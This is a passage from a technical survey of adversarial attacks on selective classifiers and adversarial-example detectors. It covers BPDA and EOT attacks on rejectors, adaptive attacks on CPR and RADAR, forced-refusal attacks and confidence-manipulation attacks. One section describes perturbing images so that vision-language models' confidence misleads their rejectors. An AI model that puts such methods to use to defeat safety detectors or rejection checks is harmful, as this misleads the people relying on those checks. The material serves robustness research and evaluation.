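There is no λ to choose, because the clean image's logits already give the wrong label with a normal margin. The original paper claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. At the same budget, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked images. A version of the detector that takes more computation, because it combines ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. It did worse because any of the ten tests can refuse a clean image, so each threshold has to be looser.

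Matching the logits of x_t does not guarantee that the altered image is as robust to noise as x_t, which probably explains why the detector still caught some attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the matching loss over random noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects clean images. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) had independently presented a very similar attack on the same detector.

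The attacker can also match a clean image's features at an earlier layer. Another of the 13 defences passes CIFAR-10 images through a fixed, pretrained network and feeds the features to a complicated system of encoders and decoders. A detector then rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual. Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise the detector's statistic directly, which was slow and didn't work. Matching the decoded class scores to those of a clean image succeeded 99% of the time, and matching the features from the pretrained network succeeded every time. The rest of the system receives only these features, so the attacker could ignore it. A detector that also uses the raw pixels or an earlier layer could still tell the adversarial image from the clean one.

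Copying logits is a stricter goal than the attacker needs, because the whole vector has to match within the budget. This is possible on an ordinarily trained network but hard on an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore think their attack would probably fail if the noise test were combined with a robust classifier, and they leave open whether a better attack exists for that combination.

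### Training the detector on these attacks

A defender can include adaptive attacks in the detector's training. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes an early version, called a dynamic adversary. In each training batch, an attack on both the classifier and the current detector alters each image with probability one half. The attack weights the classifier's loss by 1 − σ and the detector's by σ, so the detector learns only from adversarial examples that an attack can find using this joint loss.

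Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, used orthogonal PGD instead. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged, so it can lower accuracy on clean images only by refusing some of them. A separate detector network has two outputs, benign and adversarial. They first train it to detect ordinary PGD images, then train it for 20 more epochs on clean images mixed with images from orthogonal PGD attacks on the classifier and detector together.

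They tested six network architectures on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and a false-rejection rate of 5%. Before the extra training, every detector separated PGD images from clean ones perfectly, with an ROC area of 1.00, but the adaptive attacks still succeeded on average 84% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on the other two datasets. After the training, no detector let through more than 6% of either attack on CIFAR-10, and the rate on SVHN and ImageNet was 0%. Most detectors also kept an ROC area of at least 0.99 when the attack targeted a different classifier from the one used in their training.

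These results are much better than those of other detectors trained on attacks, such as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier and the per-class detectors that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. RADAR might be a real improvement, but its designers' own measurements suggest that their attacks were too weak.

The clearest sign is that the attacks in Lapid and colleagues' tests generally succeeded less often as the budget, ε, increased. They describe this as improved detection, but a larger budget can't weaken the strongest possible attack. The highest success rate they found across budgets was 17%, almost three times the highest rate at 16/255. If it came from a smaller budget, as the trend suggests, at least 17% of images were also vulnerable at 16/255 for that detector, and the attack missed most of them. The figures they give for ContraNet, another detector, do change as expected, with accuracy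 under orthogonal PGD falling from 93.7% at ε = 0.01 to 89.8% at 8/255.

The attack's loss also stopped improving after a few steps on the retrained detectors, at values orders of magnitude higher than before. Lapid and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but a detector with useless gradients would produce the same curve. The step size of 0.03, almost half the budget of 16/255, may have contributed. If each step moved the colour values by that much, the attack could easily have jumped over small regions of accepted misclassifications, as PGD did in Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments.

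The tests covered only ordinary, selective and orthogonal PGD. A stronger evaluation would use smaller steps and attack each wrong class in turn. It could also match a clean image's features in the classifier and the detector at once, since RADAR's classifiers had no adversarial training to make this difficult. Starting the 16/255 attack from images that succeeded at smaller budgets would take even less computation, and would keep the measured success rate from falling as the budget grew.

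## Attacking rejectors that give no usable gradient

The attacks described so far follow the gradient of an acceptance score, but some rejectors have no score with a useful gradient. These rejectors alter the input slightly, run the classifier again and refuse if the answer changes too much. The alteration may be random, involve rounding, or come from running a full attack on the input. Attackers can substitute a simple gradient for the missing one, average over the randomness, or use only the system's outputs.

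### Rejectors that test stability

Some rejectors alter the image in a way that would make no difference to a person looking at it. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu et al., 2019) describes an older example, Feature Squeezing, which smooths one copy of the image, reduces the number of colour levels in another and denoises a third. For each copy, it sums the absolute changes in the class probabilities, and it rejects the image if the largest sum exceeds a threshold.

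Other rejectors add random noise, as Roth and colleagues' detector does, or run a small attack on each image, as Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline does. An image that the classifier mislabels with high confidence often passes all of these tests, even if the attacker never modelled them.

### A substitute for the missing gradient

Suppose a transformation rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. Every value between 80 and 112 becomes 96. A small change to the input has no effect on the output, so the derivative is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in.

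Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) saw the lack of a usable gradient as an advantage. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, they proposed several transformations to defend classifiers that always answer, and attributed the strength of these defenses to randomness and non-differentiability.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a way to attack defences that contain a step with no usable derivative. As Tramèr and colleagues explain it, the attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, so the loss is exact. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces that step with a differentiable function that gives nearly the same output. If the step only cleans up the image, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1, often works.

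In the rounding example, the attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the rounded value and applies it to the original value. With a budget of 8, an attack can raise a colour value from 106 to 114, which changes the rounded value from 96 to 128. But it can only raise a value of 100 to 108, which still rounds to 96. The substitute gradient can be just as large for the second value, so the attack may use steps on changes that have no effect.

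Yu and colleagues used BPDA against Feature Squeezing on ImageNet. Their loss combined the cross-entropy for a target class with the change in probabilities under each transformation. The budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255, which often distorts images visibly. At a false-rejection rate of 10%, Feature Squeezing caught at most 0.2% of the adaptive attacks. It caught 67% of oblivious attacks that used the cross-entropy, but only 2% of those that used the logit margin. At this budget, an attacker who used the logit margin therefore hardly needed BPDA.

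### Consistent-prediction rejection

Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a rejector that runs PGD on every input it receives. They call it consistent prediction-based rejection, or CPR. It works as follows:

1. The classifier predicts a label ŷ for the input x.
2. Starting from x₀ = x, the defender takes m PGD steps that make ŷ less likely: xᵢ = P( xᵢ₋₁ + η · sign(∇[−log p_ŷ(xᵢ₋₁)]) ).
3. The result is T(x) = x_m. If the classifier also predicts ŷ at T(x), the system returns ŷ. Otherwise it refuses.

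Here η is the step size, and P brings the image back to within a distance ε̃ of x, called the consistency radius. This radius serves as the threshold. A larger radius catches more attacks but rejects more clean images. Chen and colleagues used a radius of 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) with ten steps for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a radius of 0.1 with 20 steps for MNIST. These radii gave about the same false-rejection rates as the thresholds in their other tests.

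CPR can use any classifier, but the base network needs to be robust. Otherwise, even clean images would lie too close to a boundary. Chen and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions within the budget. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CPR refused 9.6% of clean test images. Accuracy on the remaining images was 89.1%, compared with 84.8% for the base network on all images.

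CPR's main disadvantage is that each prediction takes more computation. An ordinary classifier needs one forward pass, while CPR needs m forward and backward passes to find T(x) and two more forward passes to compare the labels. With ten steps (m = 10), that makes 12 forward and 10 backward passes.

CPR has nearly the same design as the baseline that Laidlaw and Feizi tested in 2019, which uses a radius γ where CPR uses ε̃. They chose much larger radii on CIFAR-10. With γ = 4/255, the system refused 30.1% of clean images and had an adversarial error of 29.2%, compared with 50.9% without rejection. With γ = 8/255, it refused 47.7% and had an error of 11.7%. These errors come from a single attack, PGD with 100 steps, so the true errors could be considerably higher.

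In both designs, a boundary certainly lies within the radius if the defender's attack changes the label, but the attack can also miss a boundary that is there. The system then accepts an input that a perfect test would reject. Gradient masking usually makes a defence look stronger than it is, but here it also weakens the defence. In the extreme case, the classifier is so confident in a wrong label that the gradient rounds to zero, so the defender's PGD never moves and the system accepts the input.

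### Deriving the attack on CPR

CPR accepts a wrong label j if the classifier predicts j at both x and T(x). Chen and colleagues therefore search, for each wrong class j, for the input within the budget that maximises

log p_j(x) + log p_j(T(x))

and keep the best result over all the wrong classes. This is a joint loss in which the second term stands for acceptance. If both probabilities exceed one half, the attack has succeeded.

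The first term has an ordinary gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the second is

∇ₓ log p_j(T(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ log p_j(u), evaluated at u = T(x)

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of T. Chen and colleagues compute T(x) exactly on the forward pass and replace J(x) with the identity matrix on the backward pass. Their reason is that T(x) is close to x when the consistency radius is small. In practice, the attacker computes the gradient at T(x) and applies it to x as if the defender's perturbation were fixed.

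For an L∞ radius, there is also a stronger reason, which is that the identity is the true derivative of T almost everywhere. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so a tiny change in x normally leaves every sign the same. Each PGD step then adds the same amount as before, and the limits of the projection move with x, so T(x) moves by exactly as much as x does. However, this derivative contains no information about the jumps.

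The largest jump happens when the predicted label changes, because the defender's attack then reverses direction. In an invented example with two classes, the defender's attack can shift the wrong class's logit margin by 1, always against the current label.

| Wrong-class margin at x | Margin at T(x) | Attack objective | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −1.0 | −3.44 | Right label, accepted |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | −1.09 | Refused |
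| 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.89 | Refused |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.45 | Refused |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.68 | Wrong label, accepted |

The objective drops from −1.09 to −1.89 as the image crosses the boundary, so an attack that accepts only improvements, such as PGD with backtracking, could stop at the boundary. Ordinary PGD keeps going because the approximate gradient points towards a larger margin in every row. It also ends up with the right image if it keeps the one with the highest objective. This works because the objective stays below −1.01 before the boundary and rises above that value afterwards only when the margin exceeds 1, which is also when the rejector accepts the wrong label.

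Images have thousands of dimensions, so the defender's PGD can change direction in many more ways. A step that makes class j more likely at the current T(x) may lead the defender's PGD to a different weak point, where class j is no more likely than before. The attacker can then go back and forth without making progress. This should matter little when the radius is small compared with the budget and the classifier's output is smooth over that distance. It is a bigger concern on MNIST, where the radius is a third of the budget, than on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where it is about a sixth. The attacker could try to prevent this back-and-forth by requiring a high p_j at several points the defender's PGD might reach.

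### How much modelling the rejector helped

Chen and colleagues compared this consistent attack with AutoAttack and with a high-confidence attack that maximises log p_j(x) alone, as in their attack on confidence thresholds. The table shows robustness, which is 100% minus the robust error with rejection, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

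| Dataset and training | AutoAttack | High-confidence attack | Consistent attack | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 98.1% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 55.8% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 71.1% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 60.7% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 56.7% |
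| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.5% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 57.1% |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, most of the gain over AutoAttack came from aiming for high confidence. With TRADES on SVHN, this lowered robustness by 7.7 percentage points, and adding T(x) to the loss lowered it by another 0.5. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the figures were 3.2 and 0.1 points. The tests used 1,000 images, so 0.1 points is one image.

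On MNIST, by contrast, the high-confidence attack was slightly weaker than AutoAttack, while the consistent attack raised the error from 2.2% to 3.9% on one network and from 1.6% to 4.2% on the other. The larger consistency radius probably explains this, because high confidence at x is weaker evidence of the label at a point 0.1 away. Modelling T therefore mattered most where the argument that T(x) is close to x is weakest. None of the three attacks used any other approximation for the backward pass, so an attack with a better approximation might find more errors on MNIST.

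The next table compares CPR with the same networks using either no rejection or a plain confidence threshold. Each cell gives robustness at the training budget, then at a larger budget (0.4 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other datasets).

| Dataset and training | No rejection | Plain confidence | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 84.7% / 0.0% | 91.6% / 0.0% | 96.1% / 90.4% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 89.3% / 0.0% | 94.0% / 0.0% | 95.8% / 86.7% |
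| SVHN, adversarial training | 45.1% / 11.7% | 46.1% / 11.8% | 55.8% / 14.7% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 52.0% / 12.3% | 52.9% / 12.6% | 62.0% / 18.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 47.6% / 10.8% | 50.0% / 10.5% | 56.7% / 17.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.7% / 15.2% | 50.0% / 15.1% | 57.1% / 21.9% |

At the training budget, CPR improved on plain confidence by about seven points on CIFAR-10 and nine on SVHN, a much clearer gain than rectified confidence showed in the same series of tests. On CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, CPR's remaining error is 43.3%, and about 19 points of that come from clean images that the system rejects or mislabels.

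The defense can be robust on MNIST at 0.4 even though the base networks fail on every image there. If its test detected every decision boundary within 0.1 of an input, an attacker would have to get more than 0.1 past the boundary, and so would have to reach it within 0.3. The TRADES network was robust at 0.3 on 89.3% of the test images, so with such a test, robustness at 0.4 would be at least 89.3%. The measured figure was 86.7%, so either the defender's 20-step PGD missed some nearby boundaries or AutoAttack missed some of the base network's errors at 0.3.

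CPR's designers built every attack tailored to it, and they trained each network only once. Their search was thorough, though. The consistent attack took as many steps as their multi-target attack on confidence thresholds. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, each step also ran the defender's ten-step PGD, which added at least 270,000 gradient computations per image. They built separate attacks for an attacker who wants CPR to refuse.

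### Averaging over random steps

Noise in a rejector causes a different problem. The gradient exists, but it changes each time the attacker computes it, and a perturbation that works for one draw of the noise may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT), another technique from 2018, uses the average over many draws:

∇ₓ E_r[ L_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L_{rₖ}(x)

Here r is the random part of the defence, and r₁, …, r_n are n independent draws of it. Carlini and Wagner used the same idea to attack the dropout detector, summing the loss over several random versions of the network.

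Increasing n makes the average more reliable, but halving the sampling error takes four times as many draws and four times as much computation. The attacker should also test the finished image on new draws, because an attack can succeed on the n draws it used and fail on others.

Attacking CPR doesn't require EOT, because the defender's PGD always starts at x, so T is deterministic. If the defender started from a random point, the attacker could combine EOT with BPDA by averaging the BPDA gradient over several starting points, each of which would require a full run of the defender's PGD.

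If a random rejector draws new noise for each submission, the attacker can also resubmit a refused image until the system accepts it. A test that submits each image only once would miss this attack.

### Attacks that use only the outputs

An attacker can also do without the defence's gradients altogether. If the system reveals its probabilities and acceptance score, the attacker can estimate a gradient from them. For a random direction u and a step s, the slope of the loss along u is roughly

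[ L(x + s·u) − L(x − s·u) ] / 2s

Multiplying each slope by its direction and averaging over many directions gives an approximate gradient. A fairly large s can also reveal changes that an exact derivative misses. In the rounding example, moving a colour value of 106 up or down by 8 gives rounded values of 128 and 96, so the attacker can see the jump. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recommend trying such attacks when the loss is hard to differentiate, even if the attacker has full access to the model. However, the attacks need many queries, since each direction takes two and even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

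Other attacks need only the final output, which is a label or a refusal. The boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels and moves it towards the original image. At each step it tries a small random move sideways and a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong.

Adapting this attack to a selective classifier takes one change: the attacker keeps a move only if the system also accepts the resulting image. The attacker doesn't have to design an acceptance term or tune λ. Starting points are easy to find, because the system accepts most clean images from other classes and gives them a label that would be wrong for the image under attack.

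When the classifier abstains, the attacker sees neither the label nor how far the acceptance score was from the threshold. If the region of accepted misclassifications is narrow, nearly every random move in a boundary attack leaves it, and the attack stalls far from the original image. A failed boundary attack is therefore weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

### A detector with two opposed tests

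Yu and colleagues built their own detector around two conflicting stability tests. The first adds random noise to the image and rejects it if the class probabilities change too much. The second runs PGD on the image and rejects it if the attack needs too many steps to change the label. The PGD test has two versions, one in which the attack must reach a chosen class and one in which any new label counts.

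CPR refuses images whose labels are too easy to change. The PGD test does the opposite because Yu and colleagues used ordinarily trained networks. In these networks, a clean image usually has a decision boundary very close by, but only in a few directions, so PGD finds it quickly and random noise almost never crosses it. They expected adversarial images to lack one of these properties. An attack that uses EOT to pass the noise test pushes the image so far past the boundary that PGD needs many steps to bring it back.

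When two tests are opposed, getting past one should make it harder to get past the other. Simply adding more detectors does not necessarily have this effect. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an experiment that combined several detectors not designed to work together. Adversarial examples that fooled one detector often fooled the others, so the combination was not much more secure.

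The designers' adaptive attack used the four loss terms mentioned earlier. One term was meant to fool the classifier, and another used EOT against the noise test. The other two targeted the PGD test, which has no useful derivative because it counts steps. They rewarded images whose label would change after a single gradient step, and Yu and colleagues used BPDA to differentiate these two terms.

With a budget of 0.1 and a false-rejection rate of 20%, the detector caught at least 49% of these attacks on ImageNet and at least 37% on CIFAR-10. The results also seemed to confirm the conflict. When the cross-entropy version of the attack on ImageNet used a larger step size, the noise test's detection rate fell from 59% to 7%, but the detection rate of the PGD test with a chosen class rose from 21% to 72%.

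Yu and colleagues then replaced BPDA with exact differentiation through the gradient steps, which took 31 seconds per image instead of 14 and did not lower the worst-case detection rate. They also ran the boundary attack, which made no progress against the full set of tests. They concluded that their original attack might be the best possible one that uses gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the detector with a much simpler search. They first used 100 steps of PGD to find a confident adversarial image x′, ignoring the detector. Then they looked for a suitable point on the straight line between x′ and the original image x, using the detector's tests to decide which way to move:

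- If the image withstands noise but is too far from the boundary, move towards x.
- If it is close enough to the boundary but does not withstand noise, move towards x′.
- If it passes both tests, stop.
- If it fails both, generate a new x′ and start again.

Each move halves the remaining interval, so twenty moves narrow it to about a millionth of its original length. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 1,000 evenly spaced points, but this took several minutes per image and sometimes missed a solution that a finer search would have found. An implementation also has to check that the label is still wrong, because the clean image at one end of the line normally passes both tests.

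The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images on either dataset. The two tests conflicted, but a range of points still passed both. The designers' attacks had missed these points. The two attacks that used gradients shared the same complicated loss, so their similar results were weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues also warn against using BPDA on arbitrary functions, because it works when a function is almost differentiable and a count of attack steps is far from differentiable.

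Tramèr and colleagues also found a flaw in the detector. Its PGD moved along the raw gradient instead of the gradient's sign, so a step could be 100,000 times smaller where the classifier was confident than near a boundary. The number of steps was meant to represent the distance to the boundary, but the uneven step sizes made it a poor measure. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the sign, but they did not test this.

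## Attacks that force a refusal, and how to charge for them

Robust error with rejection counts a refusal as an error only if the image is clean. A classifier can therefore score well by accepting clean images and refusing almost everything else, including images with changes so slight that it could easily have labelled them correctly. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service can use such slight changes to force refusals.

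The damage depends on what happens after a refusal. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to classify a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, so a person has to adjust the speed. In learning-to-defer systems, a refusal passes the input to one of several experts. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025), which claims to be the first study of adversarial robustness in such systems, runs PGD against a CIFAR-100 system with three experts. The experts are more likely to be right on 58, 47 and 5 of the 100 categories, respectively, so an attacker who got an image sent to the third expert would often do as much damage as one who got a wrong label accepted.

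The system's operator can also force refusals. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a dishonest operator can make a model report high uncertainty for chosen groups of users, which denies them service while overall performance stays strong. The thesis proposes auditing the reported confidence to check that abstentions reflect genuine uncertainty.

### Charging by the size of the perturbation

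Standard robust error treats every forced refusal as a full error. That is too strict if a large perturbation has made the image hard to recognise and refusing is the sensible response. Chen and colleagues instead use a rejection loss ℓ(r), which charges between 0 and 1 for refusing a perturbation of size r and never rises as r grows. It has two forms:

- Step loss: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise
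- Ramp loss: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t

The step loss is 1 for refusing an input whose perturbation is within a fraction α₀ of the budget, and 0 for refusing one with a larger perturbation. The ramp loss falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the perturbation grows, and a larger t makes it fall faster at first.

The total robust loss is the average, over all images, of the highest cost the attacker can cause within the budget:

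L = E[ max over x̃ within ε of x of c(x̃) ]

Here c(x̃) is 1 for an accepted wrong label, ℓ(‖x̃ − x‖) for a refusal and 0 for the right label. If the attacker can't get a wrong label accepted, they maximize c(x̃) by using the smallest perturbation that the classifier refuses.

The right rejection loss varies between applications, so Chen and colleagues also measure a curve, R(α), that works for any of them. For each α between 0 and 1, R(α) is the share of images on which the attacker can either force a refusal within αε or get a wrong label accepted within the full budget ε. At α = 0 this is robust error with rejection, and at α = 1 it is standard robust error. For the step loss, the total robust loss is simply R(α₀). For the ramp loss, it is

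L = t · ∫₀¹ R(α) · (1 − α)^(t−1) dα

which for t = 1 is the area under the curve.

In the ten-image example, five images count as errors at every α: the one that the classifier refuses when clean and the four that it can accept and mislabel. The attacker can force a refusal on three more. Suppose the smallest perturbations that do this use 10%, 40% and 80% of the budget. The curve then starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 at those three points. With t = 1, the total robust loss is

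0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.67

Averaging the losses over the ten images gives the same answer. Five images have a loss of 1 each, and the three forced refusals have losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The total is 6.7, so the average is 0.67. With t = 2 the average falls to 0.621. A step loss with α₀ = 0.05 gives 0.5, because none of the forced refusals lies within the first 5% of the budget.

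Each point on a real curve requires a separate attack. Chen and colleagues measured ten values of α and interpolated between them. Only one of these values, 0.5, lies between 0.3 and 1, so their totals for the linear ramp (t = 1) are fairly rough.

### How to force a refusal

Against a confidence threshold, the attacker minimises the largest class probability. The gradient of a maximum follows only the leading class and jumps when another class draws level, which tends to happen just where confidence is lowest. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the largest logit with a smooth approximation:

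max over i of zᵢ ≈ (1/τ) · log Σᵢ exp(τzᵢ)

The attack then maximises

log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − (1/τ) · log Σᵢ exp(τzᵢ)

which is approximately the negative logarithm of the confidence. They use τ = 100, so with ten classes the approximation is off by at most log(10)/100, or about 0.023. When two classes tie for the lead, its gradient pushes both down equally. For rectified confidence, the attack adds −log A to the same loss.

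A classifier with a reject class needs no approximation, because the attacker can maximise log p_a, the log-probability of that class.

CPR refuses an input x if the label changes at T(x), the copy that the defender's own attack has perturbed. Chen and colleagues tried three attacks on it. The first minimises confidence at x alone, since T will probably lower it further and change the label. The second minimises confidence at both x and T(x). The third, the disagreement attack, maximises

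log p_j(x) − log p_j(T(x))

for each class j in turn, including the correct one, and keeps the best result.

The table shows the share of images on which the attacker could neither force a refusal nor get a wrong label accepted, at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The first column of figures gives results for the same networks without a rejector.

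| Dataset and training | No rejector | Low confidence at x | Low confidence at x and T(x) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 84.7% | 50.9% | 12.3% | 65.8% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 89.3% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 45.1% | 42.6% | 49.4% | 43.9% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 52.0% | 51.0% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 47.6% | 44.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
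| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.7% | 45.9% | 51.1% | 53.1% |

Minimising confidence at x was the strongest attack on all four SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST, minimising it at both points worked best against the adversarially trained network, and the disagreement attack worked best against the TRADES network. But the disagreement attack was the weakest of the three on the adversarially trained network, so an evaluator using only that attack would have reported 65.8% where another attack gave 12.3%.

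Adding a rejector to a classifier can't improve these figures. If an attacker can flip the classifier's label, the selective classifier must either refuse that image or accept the wrong label, and both count as errors here. Any figure above the one in the "no rejector" column means that an attack missed some images. This happened in seven of the eight SVHN and CIFAR-10 tests of the second and third attacks. The exception was the disagreement attack on the adversarially trained SVHN network. Evaluators can avoid the problem by also submitting the images that AutoAttack finds against the classifier alone.

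On MNIST, a perfect version of CPR's test would score 0%. Without a rejector, both networks fail on every image at a budget of 0.4. A point three quarters of the way to the perturbation that flips the label is inside the 0.3 budget and within 0.1, CPR's consistency radius, of a wrong label. CPR should refuse that point, unless the classifier already mislabels it. The MNIST images that survived did so because either the attack missed such a point or the defender's own PGD missed the nearby wrong label.

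These figures also show how much CPR's benefit depends on the penalty for refusals. CPR made the adversarially trained networks more robust when refusing perturbed images was not penalized. If every refusal counts against the network, CPR lowers robustness from 47.6% to 44.4% or less on CIFAR-10, and from 84.7% to 12.3% or less on MNIST.

### The confidence-calibrated network on MNIST

Charging for refusals has the clearest effect on the network from confidence-calibrated training, which is trained to give low-confidence predictions on perturbed images. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.4, its robust accuracy is 75.5% when refusals of perturbed images are free, and it refuses only 1.8% of clean images. But Chen and colleagues found that for 99.3% of test images, it refuses some perturbation no larger than 0.02, or 5% of the budget.

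The next table gives the total robust loss at a budget of 0.3. The last two columns are for adversarially trained networks.

| Charge for refusals | Confidence-calibrated | Plain confidence | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.168 | 0.084 | 0.039 |
| Up to 1% of the budget | 0.172 | 0.084 | 0.039 |
| Up to 5% of the budget | 0.926 | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| Up to 10% of the budget | 1.000 | 0.085 | 0.040 |
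| Linear ramp | 0.972 | 0.117 | 0.295 |

The jump between 1% and 5% follows from the network's training targets. The target probability for the true class is about 0.91 when the perturbation is 1% of the budget and 0.64 when it is 5%. A network that matched these targets would refuse inputs perturbed by 5% of the budget under any threshold above 0.64, even though the true class would still be much more probable than any other.

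On SVHN and CIFAR-10, this network's loss also reaches 1.000 when the charge covers 5% of the 8/255 budget. But 5% of that budget is less than half a step on the 0–255 colour scale, too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image to store. A change of one full step would probably cause many refusals too, since the training target at that size is only about 0.34. On MNIST, 5% of the 0.3 budget is almost four steps, so an attacker could save the altered image.

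In the last row of the table, CPR does worse than plain confidence when larger refusals carry some charge. Chen and colleagues mention this exception on MNIST for the ramp with t = 2, where the loss is 0.133 for CPR and 0.097 for plain confidence. The gap is wider for the linear ramp, which appears only in their appendix. With t = 4, CPR is ahead again, at 0.059 against 0.087. So the ranking of the two defences on MNIST depends on how quickly the charge falls.

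### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also damage a selective classifier without changing any of the predictor's labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lower the confidence of right predictions and raise that of wrong ones. Their attack, ACE, works as follows:

1. Compute the sign of the gradient of the confidence in the predicted label.
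2. If the prediction is right, take a single step of size ε that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, take one that raises it.
3. If the label changes, halve the step and try again, up to 15 times. If no step works, leave the image alone.

Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack. The perturbations can also be very small, because they don't have to move an image across a decision boundary.

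Galil and El-Yaniv attacked EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet. The area under its risk-coverage curve, which equals the average selective risk over all coverages, rose from 0.069 to 0.553 at ε = 0.005 (about 1.3/255). Almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were then wrong. This is close to the worst possible result, because only 22.3% of all the network's predictions were wrong to begin with. When the attacker had no access to the network's parameters and computed gradients on ten other networks instead, the area was 0.185 at the same ε and 0.301 at ε = 0.05.

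On CIFAR-10 at 64.8% coverage, attacking the part of SelectiveNet that decides whether to accept an image raised the error rate among accepted images from 0.12% to 7.5%. Attacking the softmax confidence instead raised it to 8.0%, even though SelectiveNet doesn't use that confidence to decide.

These results measure the error at a given coverage, which means the threshold is reset after the attack. If the defender keeps the old threshold, ACE can't get more wrong labels accepted than the classifier already produces on clean images, and part of the damage appears as lower coverage. The attacker also needs to know which predictions are right, or have a good substitute such as another accurate model. ACE's smallest steps are far below one colour level, so an attacker would have to feed the numbers directly into the network.

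Adversarial training gave little protection in Galil and El-Yaniv's test. It roughly halved the area at ε = 0.0005, from 0.292 to 0.145, but made no real difference at 0.005. They suggest such training concentrates on larger perturbations that change the label. Sournac and colleagues similarly warn that higher accuracy under attack can come with a worse ranking of right and wrong answers. Their training method therefore uses PGD to disturb the outputs from which the network computes its uncertainty.

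*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) studied four attacks that change a model's confidence but not its label. They make the model underconfident, make it overconfident, make its confidence as misleading as possible, or make its confidence random. The first is a forced-rejection attack if the system uses a confidence threshold. None of the defences in the study, including some designed for these attacks, fully solved the problem.

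### The same attack on vision-language models

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, extended the idea to models that answer questions about images in words. With a budget of 8/255, they changed the model's confidence while keeping its whole answer identical. They checked this by saving each altered image in 8-bit form and generating the answer again.

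Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested seven measures of confidence on four models and three sets of questions, 84 combinations in all. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the area under the ROC curve for separating right answers from wrong ones fell below 0.5 in 83 of them. The typical area fell from between 0.72 and 0.83 to at most 0.09. An attacker without this knowledge can lower the confidence of answers that look certain and raise that of the rest. They tried this on two of the measures, and the typical area fell to between 0.26 and 0.46.

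They also attacked a rejector whose fixed threshold was set to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, the attack made it accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously refused. After adjustment for each model's normal error rate, an attack aimed at this rejector left the accepted answers less accurate than if it had accepted everything, for every model and set of questions.

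A second model that checks the answers did better only when the attacker had no access to it. The average area was 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 under an attack on the answering model alone, but it fell to 0.287 when the attacker could use the checking model's gradients.

The attack on the answering model requires that model's gradients, and the altered images don't work on other models. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the range over which the attack could move the confidence by a quarter to two thirds. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack methods that estimate confidence by comparing several generated answers.

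## What theory says rejection can achieve

An attack that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none, but a proof sometimes can. In 2022, Tramèr proved that a reject option can at most double the perturbation budget at which a given level of robustness is possible, if computing time is unlimited. Other researchers have calculated how much robustness a particular rejection rule adds, or trained networks whose error under attack has a known upper bound.

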